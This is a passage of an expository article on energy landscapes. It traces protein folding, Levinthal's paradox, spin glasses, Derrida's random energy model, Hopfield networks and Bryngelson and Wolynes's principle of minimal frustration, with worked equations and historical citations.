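# Energy landscapes and folding funnels: from proteins to glasses and neural networks

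## Energy landscapes, free energy and Levinthal's paradox

An energy landscape is a function that gives an energy to every configuration of a system, together with a rule for which configurations are neighbours. The name comes from picturing configurations as places on a map and energy as height, so that a system losing energy moves downhill. Chemists use landscapes to describe how a protein, a long chain molecule, folds into its working shape. Physicists use them for magnets and glasses, and computer scientists for the training of neural networks. In 1987 Joseph Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes applied statistical tools from the study of disordered magnets to proteins. Researchers later applied the picture of folding that grew out of this work to clusters of atoms and to neural networks. These systems have quite different physics, so a result that holds for one may fail for another.

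### Configurations and neighbours

*Metastable States in High Order Short-Range Spin Glasses* defines a landscape as a set of configurations, a cost function on them, and a structure that determines which configurations are close to one another. Evolutionary biologists often draw the landscape upside down, with fitness as height and the best configurations at the peaks. *Statistical-physics approaches to RNA molecules, families and networks* (2022) explains that a minus sign converts one convention into the other.

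The shape of an energy landscape depends on which states count as neighbours as well as on their energies. Suppose that, among strings of two bits, 01 has energy 1, 10 has energy 0, and both 00 and 11 have energy 2. If a move flips one bit, 01 is a trap, because both of its neighbours have higher energy. If a move may also swap the two bits, 01 can move directly to 10, so it is no longer a trap, although the energies are the same. *Combinatorial Landscape Analysis for Dominating Set and Vertex Coloring* (2026) treats flips, swaps and the two combined as three separate neighbourhoods on the same strings.

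In a simple model of a magnet, a configuration is a list of N spins, tiny magnets that each point up or down. There are 2^N configurations, and two are neighbours if they differ in one spin. The energy is a sum over pairs of spins, and each pair contributes less when its spins point the same way or when they point opposite ways, depending on the pair. Physicists call the system frustrated if no configuration gives every pair its lower energy. For a protein, a configuration is a shape of the chain, specified by the angles of rotation about its bonds. Two shapes are neighbours if a small rotation turns one into the other.

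For a neural network, a configuration is the full list of its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network acts on the next. The loss is a single number measuring how wrong the network's outputs are on its training examples, and the loss surface is that number as a function of all the weights. Training usually starts from random weights and proceeds by gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient ∇L(w), the list of slopes of the loss L with respect to every weight, and moves the weights a little way in the direction of steepest fall, so that w becomes w − η∇L(w). The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over all the examples takes a lot of computation, so in practice each step uses a small random batch of them, a method called stochastic gradient descent. The gradient from one batch differs from the true gradient by a random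 amount, and this noise can push the weights uphill as well as down. The noise resembles the thermal jostling of a molecule, but only up to a point, since its size and direction change from place to place on the loss surface. The final aim is a low test error, the error on examples outside the training set, rather than a low loss.

### Minima, barriers and free energy

A local minimum is a configuration with lower energy than all its neighbours, though its energy may be far above the lowest on the surface. A barrier is the climb in energy needed to get from one minimum to another. The lowest route over it crosses a saddle, which is like a mountain pass, where the ground falls away ahead and behind and rises on either side. On a surface with thousands of dimensions, the energy at the saddle falls in both directions along one line and rises along every line perpendicular to it.

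Heat keeps a system moving among its configurations. At temperature T, a system in equilibrium occupies a configuration of energy E with the Boltzmann probability, p = exp(−E/k_BT)/Z. Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all configurations, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A configuration k_BT higher in energy than another is about 2.7 times less likely, and one 10 k_BT higher is about 22,000 times less likely. Air thins with height because molecules have more gravitational energy higher up.

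A large group of configurations can be more probable than a small group with lower energy. The entropy of a group of W equally likely configurations is S = k_B ln W, so it increases with the number of configurations. Ten coins can show ten heads in one way and five heads in 252 ways, so five heads has the higher entropy. The free energy, F = E − TS, combines energy and entropy, and the group with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Suppose one configuration has energy 0 and a thousand others each have energy ε. The free energies of the two groups are 0 and ε − k_BT ln 1000, which are equal when k_BT is about ε/6.9. Below that temperature the system is mostly in the single low-energy configuration, and above it the system is mostly in the other thousand.

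A phase transition is an abrupt switch of this kind in a large system, such as the melting of ice at 0 °C. Ice has lower energy, while water has higher entropy, and both differences grow with the number of molecules, which makes the switch sharp. In a first-order transition such as melting, a free-energy barrier separates the two phases. Very clean water can stay liquid below 0 °C because it has not yet crossed that barrier.

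### Protein chains and Anfinsen's experiment

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty kinds that the cell links in a definite order called the sequence. Each amino acid has a side chain that sticks out from the backbone. Some side chains attract water, and others, called hydrophobic, cluster away from it. The chain is flexible because the backbone can rotate at two bonds per amino acid. Folding brings together amino acids that lie far apart in the sequence, and two that touch form a contact. The native state is the folded, working shape with the small fluctuations around it.

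The height of a protein's energy landscape is a kind of free energy that changes with temperature. *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, by Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues, obtains it by averaging over the positions of the surrounding water molecules. This averaging produces effects such as the attraction between two hydrophobic groups, but the height excludes the entropy of the chain itself. Dill and Chan (1997), in *From Levinthal to pathways to funnels*, plot this height on the vertical axis and use the landscape's width to represent the number of shapes. Because one can average over more or fewer motions, Wesołowski (2026) argues in *Multiscale frameworks for exploring protein energy landscapes* that a biomolecule has no single landscape. Drawings with one or two horizontal axes lose more information, because they can place shapes separated by a high barrier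 next to each other.

The evidence that the sequence fixes the native state comes from the biochemist Christian Anfinsen's work on ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 amino acids that cuts RNA. Four disulfide bonds, each joining two sulphur atoms, hold it together, and the eight side chains that form them can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways. In his Nobel lecture, *Studies on the Principles That Govern the Folding of Protein Chains*, Anfinsen (1972) describes how his group broke the bonds and let them re-form in concentrated urea, which keeps the chain unfolded. This gave a mixture of pairings with about 1% of the normal activity. When they removed the urea and added a little mercaptoethanol, which lets disulfide bonds exchange partners, the mixture turned into a single product that they could not distinguish from native ribonuclease. Anfinsen's conclusion, the thermodynamic hypothesis, is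 that in its normal surroundings a protein's native state is the one with the lowest free energy for the whole system, and that the sequence therefore determines it.

Textbooks often add that the denatured enzyme recovers completely in air without any reagent. Gambardella, Notari and colleagues could not reproduce this in *The Anfinsen Dogma* (2022). They recovered at most 49% of the activity without a reagent to reshuffle the disulfide bonds, and reached full activity only with one. The hypothesis still holds, and the result gives a concrete example of a trap. A chain with the wrong bonds stays in a local minimum until something lowers the barrier to exchanging them.

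The hypothesis has limits. *Proteins with cognition-associated structural changes in a rat model of aging* reports that only 60% of the proteins of the bacterium *E. coli* and 76% of those of yeast can refold unaided within five minutes. When many chains are present, the native state may not have the lowest free energy. Jiang and Eisenberg (2025), in *To What Extent is Anfinsen's Thermodynamic Hypothesis Consistent With the Formation*, place amyloid fibrils, the stacked aggregates found in Alzheimer's disease, below native states in free energy. Fibrils still take decades to form in the body because the first few chains to assemble must cross a high barrier. Anfinsen's hypothesis is safest when applied to a single isolated chain, which is the system that folding theory mostly describes.

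Small proteins fold in an all-or-none way, called two-state folding. At any moment nearly every molecule is either native or unfolded, and half-folded ones are too rare to detect. Bryngelson and colleagues cite two signs of two-state folding. Different probes, such as fluorescence and the rotation of polarised light, show the transition at the same point, and on the longest time scales folding follows a single exponential curve. Anfinsen's measurements on another enzyme, staphylococcal nuclease, show that the two-state description is a close approximation. The protein switched between folded and disordered over a narrow range of acidity around pH 3.9, although one of its four histidines and one of its seven tyrosines (two kinds of amino acid) became disordered slightly earlier.

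Two-state folding implies a free-energy barrier between the two populations. Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020), in *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, estimate the folding time as t ~ τ exp(ΔG/RT). ΔG is the height of the barrier, RT is the thermal energy per mole (about 0.6 kilocalories at room temperature), and τ, between 1 and 10 nanoseconds, is the time one amino acid takes to join a growing piece of structure. A protein that folds in one second with τ at 10 nanoseconds has a barrier of about 18 RT, or 11 kilocalories per mole. The native state is only a few kilocalories per mole more stable than the unfolded state. With a difference of 3 kilocalories per mole, there are about 150 folded molecules for each unfolded one.

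### Levinthal's paradox

Anfinsen's hypothesis identifies the state in which the chain ends up but doesn't explain how the chain gets there in time. The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal raised this problem in a talk whose notes survive as Levinthal (1969), *How to Fold Graciously*. He considered a protein of 150 amino acids with 450 adjustable angles. Specifying each angle to about a tenth of a radian gives 10³⁰⁰ configurations, yet a protein folds in seconds and could try at most about 10⁸ of them in that time.

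Bryngelson and colleagues restate the argument with much more cautious numbers. They assume that each amino acid has only two possible shapes, so a chain of 100 has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At one picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds) each, visiting them all takes 10¹⁸ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁰ years, which is longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years. Assuming a more flexible chain makes the search even longer. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, allow three states for each of 100 bonds and ten trials per picosecond, and arrive at 10²⁷ years.

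Levinthal did not believe that proteins search in this way. He proposed that local interactions form quickly and guide the rest of the chain along a pathway. He also doubted that the native state had to have the lowest free energy, and thought a deep enough local minimum would be sufficient. His evidence was a mutant of alkaline phosphatase that would re-form only below 37 °C but, once formed, was stable up to 90 °C, which shows that how a protein folds or assembles can matter. However, the slow step turned out to be the joining of two finished chains, so the experiment has little bearing on how one chain folds. Later authors often cite *Are There Pathways for Protein Folding* (Levinthal, 1968) for the famous estimate, but the paper argues for pathways without giving it.

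The weak step in Levinthal's argument is the assumption that every shape is equally likely along the way. The energy landscape would then be like a golf course, flat everywhere except for a single hole at the native state. In that landscape, a chain with 99 of its 100 amino acids in the right shape has no lower energy than a random one, and nothing holds the 99 in place while the last one moves, so the search is blind. Ivankov and Finkelstein calculate that a real golf course with room for 2¹⁰⁰ holes would be much bigger than the solar system.

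Bryngelson and colleagues point out that the same reasoning would imply that crystals cannot form. The atoms of a cooling liquid have vastly more disordered arrangements than ordered ones, and a liquid that had to try them all would never freeze. But an atom that joins a small piece of crystal lowers its energy and tends to stay there, so the liquid can freeze without sampling most of its arrangements. For this reason, Dill and Chan call the paradox an artefact of treating the landscape as flat. The problem does not arise in the same form on a folding funnel, a landscape on which energy falls, on average, as the chain comes to resemble its native state.

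How much slope does a chain need? Zwanzig and colleagues worked this out for a deliberately simple chain of N bonds, each of them correct or incorrect independently of the others. A correct bond goes wrong at rate k₀, and a wrong one comes right at rate k₁. If there are ν wrong states per bond and each costs an extra energy U, the ratio of the rates is K = k₀/k₁ = ν exp(−U/k_BT). The result follows in a few steps:

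- In equilibrium each bond is correct with probability 1/(1 + K), so all N are correct together with probability 1/(1 + K)^N.
- The fully correct chain has N bonds that can go wrong, so it lasts on average 1/(Nk₀) before one of them does.
- The time between visits to the correct state is this lifetime divided by the probability of being there, which gives t ≈ (1 + K)^N/(Nk₀).

With no energy penalty and two wrong states per bond, K = 2 and the formula gives Levinthal's 3^N. For N = 100 and k₁ = 10⁹ per second, the time is around 10²⁹ years. If each wrong bond instead carries a penalty of 2 k_BT, roughly the energy of thermal motion, K drops to 0.27, the factor 3¹⁰⁰ shrinks to 1.27¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁰, and the time falls to about one second. The value of k₁ is a guess, but an error of a few powers of ten hardly matters because the penalty shortens the time by a factor of more than 10³⁶.

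This answers Levinthal's arithmetic but does not explain folding. In the same model, with the same energy penalty, the chain is fully correct only one part in 2.5 × 10¹⁰ of the time. It reaches the native state within a second and loses it again within a tenth of a nanosecond. Raising the penalty to about 5 k_BT per bond makes the native state reasonably stable, but the chain then reaches it within nanoseconds, and no barrier separates folded from unfolded. Because the bonds are independent, the number of correct ones always clusters around a single average, so two distinct populations never appear. Zwanzig and colleagues offered the model only as an elementary answer to Levinthal, and it includes just one of the many energetic effects in a real protein. Ivankov and Finkelstein set a harder test, based on the fact that proteins still fold at the midpoint of the transition, where the native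 and unfolded states are equally stable. A theory of folding therefore has to produce a stable native state, a barrier in front of it, and a crossing time of seconds or minutes under the same conditions.

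## Spin glasses, the random energy model and Hopfield networks, 1975 to 1987

In the simple chain of Zwanzig and colleagues, each bond can take its best state regardless of the others, but interactions in a real protein can conflict. A side chain that moves closer to one neighbour may have to move away from another. Physicists began developing a theory of such conflicts in 1975, while trying to explain spin glasses, an unusual kind of magnet. Bryngelson and Wolynes later took their statistical tools from this theory, and the Hopfield network, an early neural network, also grew out of it.

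### Magnets with conflicting interactions

A spin glass is a magnet whose spins freeze in random-looking directions below a certain temperature. The standard example is copper with a little manganese dissolved in it. The manganese atoms carry the spins and sit at random places in the copper, and the interaction between two of them changes sign as the distance between them grows. Some pairs therefore favour pointing the same way (a ferromagnetic interaction) and others opposite ways (an antiferromagnetic one). Experiments in 1972 on alloys of gold with a little iron showed that their response to a weak magnetic field peaks sharply at one temperature, although the alloys do not become magnetic as a whole there.

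Edwards and Anderson (1975), in *Theory of spin glasses*, explained the peak as the point at which each spin acquires its own preferred direction. This order does not show up in the total magnetisation, because the directions cancel. Their order parameter, q, is instead the average product of a spin's direction now and its direction long afterwards, so it is 0 if the two directions are unrelated and 1 if the spins never move. In their theory q is 0 above the critical temperature and rises to 1 at absolute zero. They likened the change to the setting of a gel, in which each long molecule still has a random shape but keeps the same one. They also noted that the alloy has many local minima, inaccessible from one another, but set this aside as irrelevant to their argument, though it later became the main subject of the field.

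In the form most physicists now use, each spin sᵢ is +1 (up) or −1 (down), and the energy is

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs on a lattice. A positive Jᵢⱼ is ferromagnetic and a negative one antiferromagnetic. Chance fixes the J's once and for all, and only the spins move afterwards, much as a protein's sequence stays the same while the chain changes shape.

This model is very hard to solve on a three-dimensional lattice. David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a simpler one in *Solvable model of a spin-glass* (1975), in which every spin interacts with every other and each J is drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The roughly N random interactions acting on each spin mostly cancel, so their sum grows only as √N, and dividing the J's by √N keeps the energy per spin finite as the system grows. If the J's have a positive average that is large compared with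 their spread, the model orders like an ordinary magnet. If the spread dominates, it becomes a spin glass.

### Frustration

Gérard Toulouse named this conflict frustration in 1977. The smallest example is a triangle of three spins whose bonds all have strength 1. *Advanced Statistical Physics* (Cugliandolo, 2019) lists the triangle's eight states, which come in pairs because reversing all three spins leaves the energy unchanged.

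| Spins 1, 2 and 3 (same energy with all reversed) | All bonds ferromagnetic | Bond 1–2 antiferromagnetic |
|---|---|---|
| up, up, up | −3 | −1 |
| down, up, up | +1 | −1 |
| up, down, up | +1 | −1 |
| up, up, down | +1 | +3 |

With three ferromagnetic bonds, two states share the lowest energy of −3, and every bond in them is satisfied, meaning that it has its lower energy. Making one bond antiferromagnetic raises the lowest energy to −1, which six of the eight states share, each with one unsatisfied bond. In the ferromagnetic triangle the two lowest states are separate minima, and a system that flips one spin at a time has to climb by 4 in energy to get from one to the other. In the frustrated triangle the six lowest states form a ring, and single flips lead all the way round it without changing the energy.

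Toulouse's test for frustration is to multiply the signs of the bonds around a closed loop. If the product is negative, as it is when the loop has an odd number of antiferromagnetic bonds, no arrangement of the spins satisfies every bond. A bond is satisfied when its sign equals the product of its two spins, each of which is +1 or −1. If every bond were satisfied, the product of the signs would equal the product of these spin pairs around the loop. Each spin belongs to two of the bonds, so it appears twice in that product and cancels, which leaves +1.

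Random interactions need not be frustrated. In the Mattis model, each Jᵢⱼ equals ξᵢξⱼ, where the values ξᵢ = ±1 form a random pattern. The signs of the interactions look random, but their product around any loop is always positive because each ξ appears twice. *Frustrated spin systems* (Erzan, 1984) shows that this model is equivalent to an ordinary ferromagnet: if one calls a spin "up" whenever it agrees with the pattern, all the bonds become ferromagnetic. If the signs are instead independent and equally likely, half the smallest loops of a square lattice are frustrated on average.

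A large frustrated lattice has very many lowest-energy states. Kirkpatrick estimated their entropy by simulation in *Frustration and ground-state degeneracy in spin glasses* (1977). On a square lattice with half its bonds antiferromagnetic, he found 0.099 k_B per spin, which means about 20,000 lowest states for 100 spins. In three dimensions the figure was 0.062 k_B. Vannimenus, Maillard and de Sèze (1979), in *Ground-state correlations in the two-dimensional Ising frustration model*, compared the lowest states of square samples of 18 × 18 spins. They found that one group of spins, on average more than half the total, kept the same orientations relative to one another in all of these states. The lowest energy was about −1.40 per spin, against −2 for a lattice without frustration, so about 15% of the bonds were broken.

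A system can take a long time to move between low-energy states. *Frustration in Biomolecules* (Ferreiro, Komives and Wolynes, 2013) describes a lattice with only a few frustrated loops that has two low-energy arrangements, one with most spins up and one with most spins down. Both break the same number of bonds, but the system can pass from one to the other only through a long and complicated series of flips. With many frustrated loops, a cooled sample may never reach equilibrium.

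### The random energy model

The French physicist Bernard Derrida found a way to keep the statistics of such a landscape while discarding its geometry. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the energy of any one configuration is a sum of many random terms. Over all possible draws of the J's it follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance NJ²/2, where J now stands for the typical strength of the interactions. Derrida (1980), in *The Random Energy Model*, kept this distribution and replaced everything else with a simple assumption. The system has 2^N states, and each state's energy is an independent random draw from

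P(E) = (πNJ²)^(−1/2) exp(−E²/NJ²).

The model's properties follow from counting the states at each energy. Temperatures below are in units of energy, so k_B = 1.

- The average number of states near energy E is 2^N times P(E). Apart from a factor that matters little when N is large, this is exp(N ln 2 − E²/NJ²).
- Where the exponent is positive the number is enormous, and the true count in one sample differs from the average only by about its square root. Where the exponent is negative the average is far below one, so a typical sample has no states there at all.
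- The lowest energy lies where the exponent reaches zero, at E₀ = −NJ√(ln 2), or about −0.83NJ.
- Above that energy the entropy is the logarithm of the count, S(E) = N ln 2 − E²/NJ².
- In equilibrium the free energy E − TS is at its minimum, which requires dS/dE = 1/T. This gives E = −NJ²/2T, and putting it back into the entropy gives S = N(ln 2 − J²/4T²).

The entropy falls as the temperature drops and reaches zero at

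T_g = J/(2√(ln 2)) ≈ 0.60J.

At this point E equals E₀, so the system reaches the bottom of its energy range at a temperature above zero, and further cooling cannot lower its energy. The specific heat, the energy needed to warm the system by one degree, drops from 2 ln 2 per spin just above T_g to zero below it. Derrida's T_g is the simplest example of a glass temperature, below which a system stays in a few of its lowest states.

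The edge at E₀ is sharp even in a small system. With 100 spins there are about 10³⁰ states and E₀ is about −83J. An energy window of width J around −50J contains roughly 10¹⁸ states, while a window of the same width around −90J contains a state in only about one sample in two million.

The freezing temperature can also be written as T_g = ΔE/√(2S₀), where ΔE = J√(N/2) is the standard deviation of the energies and S₀ = N ln 2 is the total entropy. T_g therefore rises with the roughness of the landscape and falls as the number of states grows. Because this form contains no quantities specific to spins, it was easy to apply to protein chains with random sequences.

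Water freezes into ice because one particular arrangement has much lower energy than the rest. Derrida's random energy model also freezes, but into states whose energies are low only by chance, and a new draw of the energies would replace them with different ones. If neighbouring states differ by one spin flip, each state has N neighbours with unrelated energies, and it is a local minimum if its energy is the lowest of the N + 1. On average, 2^N/(N + 1) states are local minima, or about 10²⁸ for 100 spins. The energies around a state don't indicate where the lowest state lies, so the search is as blind as on Levinthal's golf course, and the local minima can also trap the system.

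Despite its simplicity, the model gives fair estimates for more realistic magnets. Derrida used it to calculate the lowest energy of spin glasses on ordinary lattices and came within 10% of the true values. Olivieri and Picco (1984), in *On the Existence of Thermodynamics for the Random Energy Model*, later proved that the model's free energy per spin converges to a definite value at every temperature as the system grows.

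### Correlated energies and replica symmetry breaking

The random energy model can be solved because its energies are independent, but this independence is also its least realistic feature. Changing one spin in a real magnet alters only the energy terms that contain it, so similar configurations have similar energies. The overlap of two configurations is the number of spins on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by N. Derrida's formula for pairs of states in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model implies that the correlation between their energies is the square of the overlap. Two configurations of 100 spins that differ in a single spin have an overlap of 0.98 and energies with a correlation of 0.96. In the random energy model, the correlation is zero. That value is accurate only for configurations that agree on about half their spins. The random energy model is nevertheless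 the limit of a family of magnets, the p-spin models, in which spins interact in ever larger groups.

Derrida (1985) restored some of the correlation in *A generalization of the Random Energy Model which includes correlations between energies*. He sorted the states into groups and made each energy the sum of two random numbers, one shared by the whole group and one specific to the state. If the groups differ enough in energy, the system freezes in two steps as it cools. It first settles into a few of the lowest-energy groups, while still moving freely among the many states inside them, and at a lower temperature it freezes into individual states. If the groups differ too little, it freezes in a single step, as in the original model. With more levels of grouping, the freezing can become gradual.

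A similar hierarchy had already emerged from the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, by a much less direct route. The free energy of a sample is −T ln Z, where Z is the sum of Boltzmann factors over all configurations, and it has to be averaged over all possible draws of the J's. Averaging a logarithm is difficult, so Edwards and Anderson used the replica method, which starts from the identity that ln Z is the limit of (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n goes to zero. For a whole number n, Zⁿ describes n copies, or replicas, of the sample with the same J's, and its average is much easier to find. The method calculates this average for whole n and then continues the formula down to zero.

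Sherrington and Kirkpatrick assumed that all replicas are equivalent, so that every pair has the same overlap. Their solution gave an entropy of about −0.16 k_B per spin at absolute zero. The calculation had to contain an error, because entropy cannot be negative when at least one state is available. Giorgio Parisi found a consistent solution by letting the overlaps between replicas differ, a step known as replica symmetry breaking, and in 1983 he explained its physical meaning. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick retrace the problem and its solution in *50 years of spin glass theory* (2025).

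Suppose that two copies of the same sample, with identical J's, cool separately. If replica symmetry holds, they reach the same equilibrium state, and their overlap always has the same value. If it is broken, the sample has many equilibrium states in separate valleys of the landscape. The copies may then end up in different valleys, so their overlap can vary. In the random energy model below T_g, the copies either share a state and have overlap 1 or occupy unrelated states and have overlap 0. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, every value up to a maximum occurs, and the valleys form a family tree in which the two most alike of any three are equally distant from the third. Every spin in that model interacts with every other. Whether the same picture holds for magnets whose spins interact only with near neighbours is still an open question, as Pei (2025) notes in *Statistical physics for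 artificial neural networks*.

### Hopfield's network

The interactions in a spin glass are random. The physicist John Hopfield considered choosing them to put the energy minima in particular places. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), he described a network of N simple neurons, each either firing or silent, joined by connections of adjustable strength. A state of the network is the list of which neurons are firing. He wanted each memory to be a stable state, so that the network, started from a damaged or partial version of a memory, would move to the complete one. His example was recovering a full bibliographic reference from a surname and a date.

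The neurons update one at a time, in random order. Each adds up its inputs, weighted by the strengths Tᵢⱼ of its connections, and fires if the total is above a threshold, normally zero. Hopfield defined the energy of a state as

E = −½ Σ Tᵢⱼ Vᵢ Vⱼ,

where Vᵢ is 1 for a firing neuron and 0 for a silent one. If each connection has the same strength in both directions, a change ΔVᵢ in one neuron changes E by −ΔVᵢ times that neuron's total input. A neuron switches on only when its input is positive and off only when it is negative, so the energy never rises. The network runs downhill until it reaches a local minimum and stays there. It behaves like a spin glass at zero temperature.

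The strengths come from a learning rule that Hopfield took from earlier work on memory. With neurons written as spins of +1 and −1, and p patterns to store, each a list of values ξᵢ = ±1, the rule is

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢ ξⱼ,

where the sum runs over the p patterns. Two neurons with the same value in most of the patterns get a positive connection, and two that usually differ get a negative one. Putting the rule into the spin-glass energy gives, apart from a constant, E = −(N/2) Σ m², where m is the overlap of the current state with each pattern in turn. These connections made the network the first widely studied energy landscape shaped by learning.

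With one stored pattern, the J's are those of the Mattis model, and no loop is frustrated. The energy depends only on m² and falls steadily as the state comes to resemble either the pattern or its mirror image, in which every neuron is reversed. These two states are the only minima and have equal energy, and the network reaches one of them from almost any start.

Adding patterns introduces frustration. For example, a network of three neurons might store the patterns (+, +, −), (+, −, +) and (−, +, +). For each pair of neurons, one pattern contributes +1 and the other two contribute −1, so all three connections are negative and form a frustrated triangle. The six lowest states are the three patterns and their mirror images. Flipping one neuron can move the network from one pattern to the mirror image of another without changing the energy, so the network cannot hold on to any of the patterns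 it has stored.

A Hopfield network with more neurons can store more patterns. When the network's state equals one of the stored patterns, the input to each neuron is a signal of size 1 that favours the correct value, plus random noise from the other patterns with a typical size of √(p/N), where p is the number of patterns and N the number of neurons. While p is much smaller than N, the noise rarely outweighs the signal. As p grows, more neurons take the wrong value, and each wrong neuron weakens the signal to the others. Beyond some ratio p/N, the errors multiply and the network can no longer recall the patterns.

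In Hopfield's simulations of 100 neurons, 5 random patterns were almost always stable. With 15, about half the patterns moved to a stable state with fewer than five errors, and the rest moved far away. With 500, none was stable. He put the practical limit for N neurons at about 0.15N patterns. He also simulated a network of 30 neurons storing 5 patterns. When the starting state differed from a pattern in at most five neurons, the network reached that pattern more than 90% of the time. From random starts, about 85% of runs ended in a pattern or its mirror image, about 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning, and the remaining 5% ended very close to a pattern. The states with no obvious meaning are spurious minima, which match no stored pattern. Some are mixtures, such as the state in which each neuron takes the value it has in the majority of three patterns.

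Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) gave an exact theory in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, applying the replica method to a very large network in which the number of patterns is a fixed fraction of N. They found two thresholds, at 0.051N and 0.138N patterns. Below the first, the stored patterns (each with very few neurons wrong) are the lowest states of the landscape. Between the two, they are still local minima, behind barriers that grow in proportion to N, but spin-glass states that resemble none of the patterns have lower energy. Above the second, the minima near the patterns vanish and only the spin-glass states remain. This loss is abrupt, since a recalled pattern has only 1.5% of its neurons wrong just below the threshold.

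The calculation also settled a disagreement. Other researchers had shown that the network can store only about N/(2 ln N) patterns, a fraction of N that shrinks to zero as the network grows, but their result requires every neuron to be right. For 1,000 neurons the limit is about 72 patterns, compared with 138 if a few errors are allowed. Amit and colleagues assumed that the replicas are equivalent, and this assumption fails here too, because it gives a slightly negative entropy at absolute zero. For the states near the patterns, the entropy at the capacity limit is about −0.0014 per neuron, more than a hundred times smaller in magnitude than in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. They expected the corrected capacity to be, if anything, slightly above 0.138N.

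Between the two thresholds, a Hopfield network can still recall its memories, although they are not its lowest-energy states. A network that starts close enough to a memory settles into that memory, and the surrounding energy barriers keep it there. Levinthal had imagined a protein's native state in much the same way.

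## The principle of minimal frustration, 1987

A Hopfield network can recall a pattern only while the other stored patterns add little noise to its connections. Similarly, a protein's native state has to stand out from the enormous number of other shapes whose energies its sequence also fixes. In *Spin glasses and the statistical mechanics of protein folding*, Bryngelson and Wolynes (1987) worked out what this requires and proposed the principle of minimal frustration, which holds that the interactions in a natural protein agree with one another in the native state far better than those in a random sequence.

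### Conflicts within a chain

A random chain is usually frustrated. Ferreiro and colleagues give the example of a water-loving side chain with hydrophobic ones on either side of it in the sequence. The hydrophobic side chains lower their energy by moving into the interior, but they pull the water-loving one in with them, and its energy rises unless it meets a suitable partner there. If it stays at the surface, its neighbours have to stay there too. Bryngelson and colleagues describe a conflict that arises in most sequences. Hydrogen bonds hold a helix together, and some of the groups that form them lack partners at its ends, but helices have to end for the chain to pack into a compact shape. The low-energy shapes of a random chain are therefore compromises, and they usually have few contacts in common.

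The Japanese biophysicist Nobuhiro Gō had already argued that natural proteins avoid most of these conflicts. At the time, simple rules could predict a protein's secondary structure, its local helices and strands, fairly well from its sequence. Many researchers took this as a sign that interactions between nearby amino acids dominate. In *Protein Conformation, Its Prediction and Folding Process*, Gō (1983) explained the same success with the consistency principle, which holds that the different kinds of energy that stabilise the native state all favour the same structure. In *The consistency principle in protein structure and pathways of folding* (1984), he stated more exactly that, to a first approximation, each energy term is at its own minimum in the native state.

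Bryngelson and Wolynes credited Gō and relied on the same evidence, that secondary-structure prediction works better than it would if native states were full of conflicts. They added a theory of misfolded shapes. Models that strictly follow Gō's principle count only the interactions present in the native state, so nothing holds misfolded shapes together. Bryngelson and Wolynes also assigned energies to non-native interactions, so they could calculate how consistent a protein's interactions must be for it to fold. *Buffed energy landscapes* (Plotkin and Wolynes, 2003) treats Gō's perfect consistency as the extreme case of minimal frustration. Changing a single amino acid can make many real proteins more stable, which shows that they fall short of this extreme.

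### A random energy function with the right statistics

The 1987 model gives each amino acid one native state and ν others. Measurements of the entropy that a chain loses on folding suggested that ν is about 10. The energy has three parts:

- Each amino acid has an energy that depends on its own state. This is −ε₀ in the native state. In the other states it is random, with mean −ε̄ and standard deviation Δε.
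- Neighbours along the chain interact, for example through the hydrogen bonds of a helix. The energy is −J₀ if both are in their native states. Otherwise it is random, with mean −J̄ and standard deviation ΔJ.
- Each amino acid also touches z others that are distant in the sequence, where z is 2 or 3. These contacts have energy −K₀ if both partners are native, and random energies with mean −K̄ and standard deviation ΔK otherwise.

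Minimal frustration is the assumption that ε₀, J₀ and K₀ are larger than the corresponding averages, so that native interactions are stronger than typical non-native ones. The J and K terms always appear together, so they can be combined as L₀ = J₀ + zK₀, L̄ = J̄ + zK̄ and ΔL² = ΔJ² + zΔK².

A real protein's sequence and the laws of chemistry determine its non-native energies. But the true energy function depends on the state and position of every amino acid, so using it to sum over all shapes is impractical. Finding the free energy requires only the number of shapes at each energy, so Bryngelson and Wolynes replaced the true function with a random one that has the same statistical character. They compared this step with Eugene Wigner's use of random matrices to describe the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. They also assumed, as Derrida had in the random energy model, that each shape's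 energy is an independent draw. They reasoned that changing the state of one amino acid swings the rest of the chain around and brings quite different parts into contact.

Let ρ be the fraction of amino acids in their native states, scattered at random along the chain. An interaction between two amino acids is then native with probability ρ². The total energy is a sum of many terms, so it follows a Gaussian distribution. Per amino acid, its mean and variance are

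mean = −ε̄ − L̄ − (ε₀ − ε̄)ρ − (L₀ − L̄)ρ²,

variance = Δε²(1 − ρ) + ΔL²(1 − ρ²).

The number of shapes with a given ρ gives an entropy per amino acid of

s(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln[(1 − ρ)/ν].

With temperature in units of energy, the free energy per amino acid is the mean, minus the variance divided by 2T, minus Ts. The variance lowers the free energy because the chain spends more of its time in shapes whose random energies happen to be low. Written out in full, this is

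f(ρ) = −(ε̄ + L̄) − (Δε² + ΔL²)/2T − aρ − bρ² + Tρ ln ρ + T(1 − ρ) ln[(1 − ρ)/ν],

where a = ε₀ − ε̄ − Δε²/2T and b = L₀ − L̄ − ΔL²/2T. Each of these coefficients is the energy advantage of the native state, less the benefit that non-native states get from their random energies.

The simple chain of Zwanzig and colleagues lacks the ρ² term, so it never splits into folded and unfolded populations. When b is large enough, f has two minima separated by a barrier. A native amino acid lowers the energy only a little while its neighbours are non-native, so the energy falls slowly at first and faster later.

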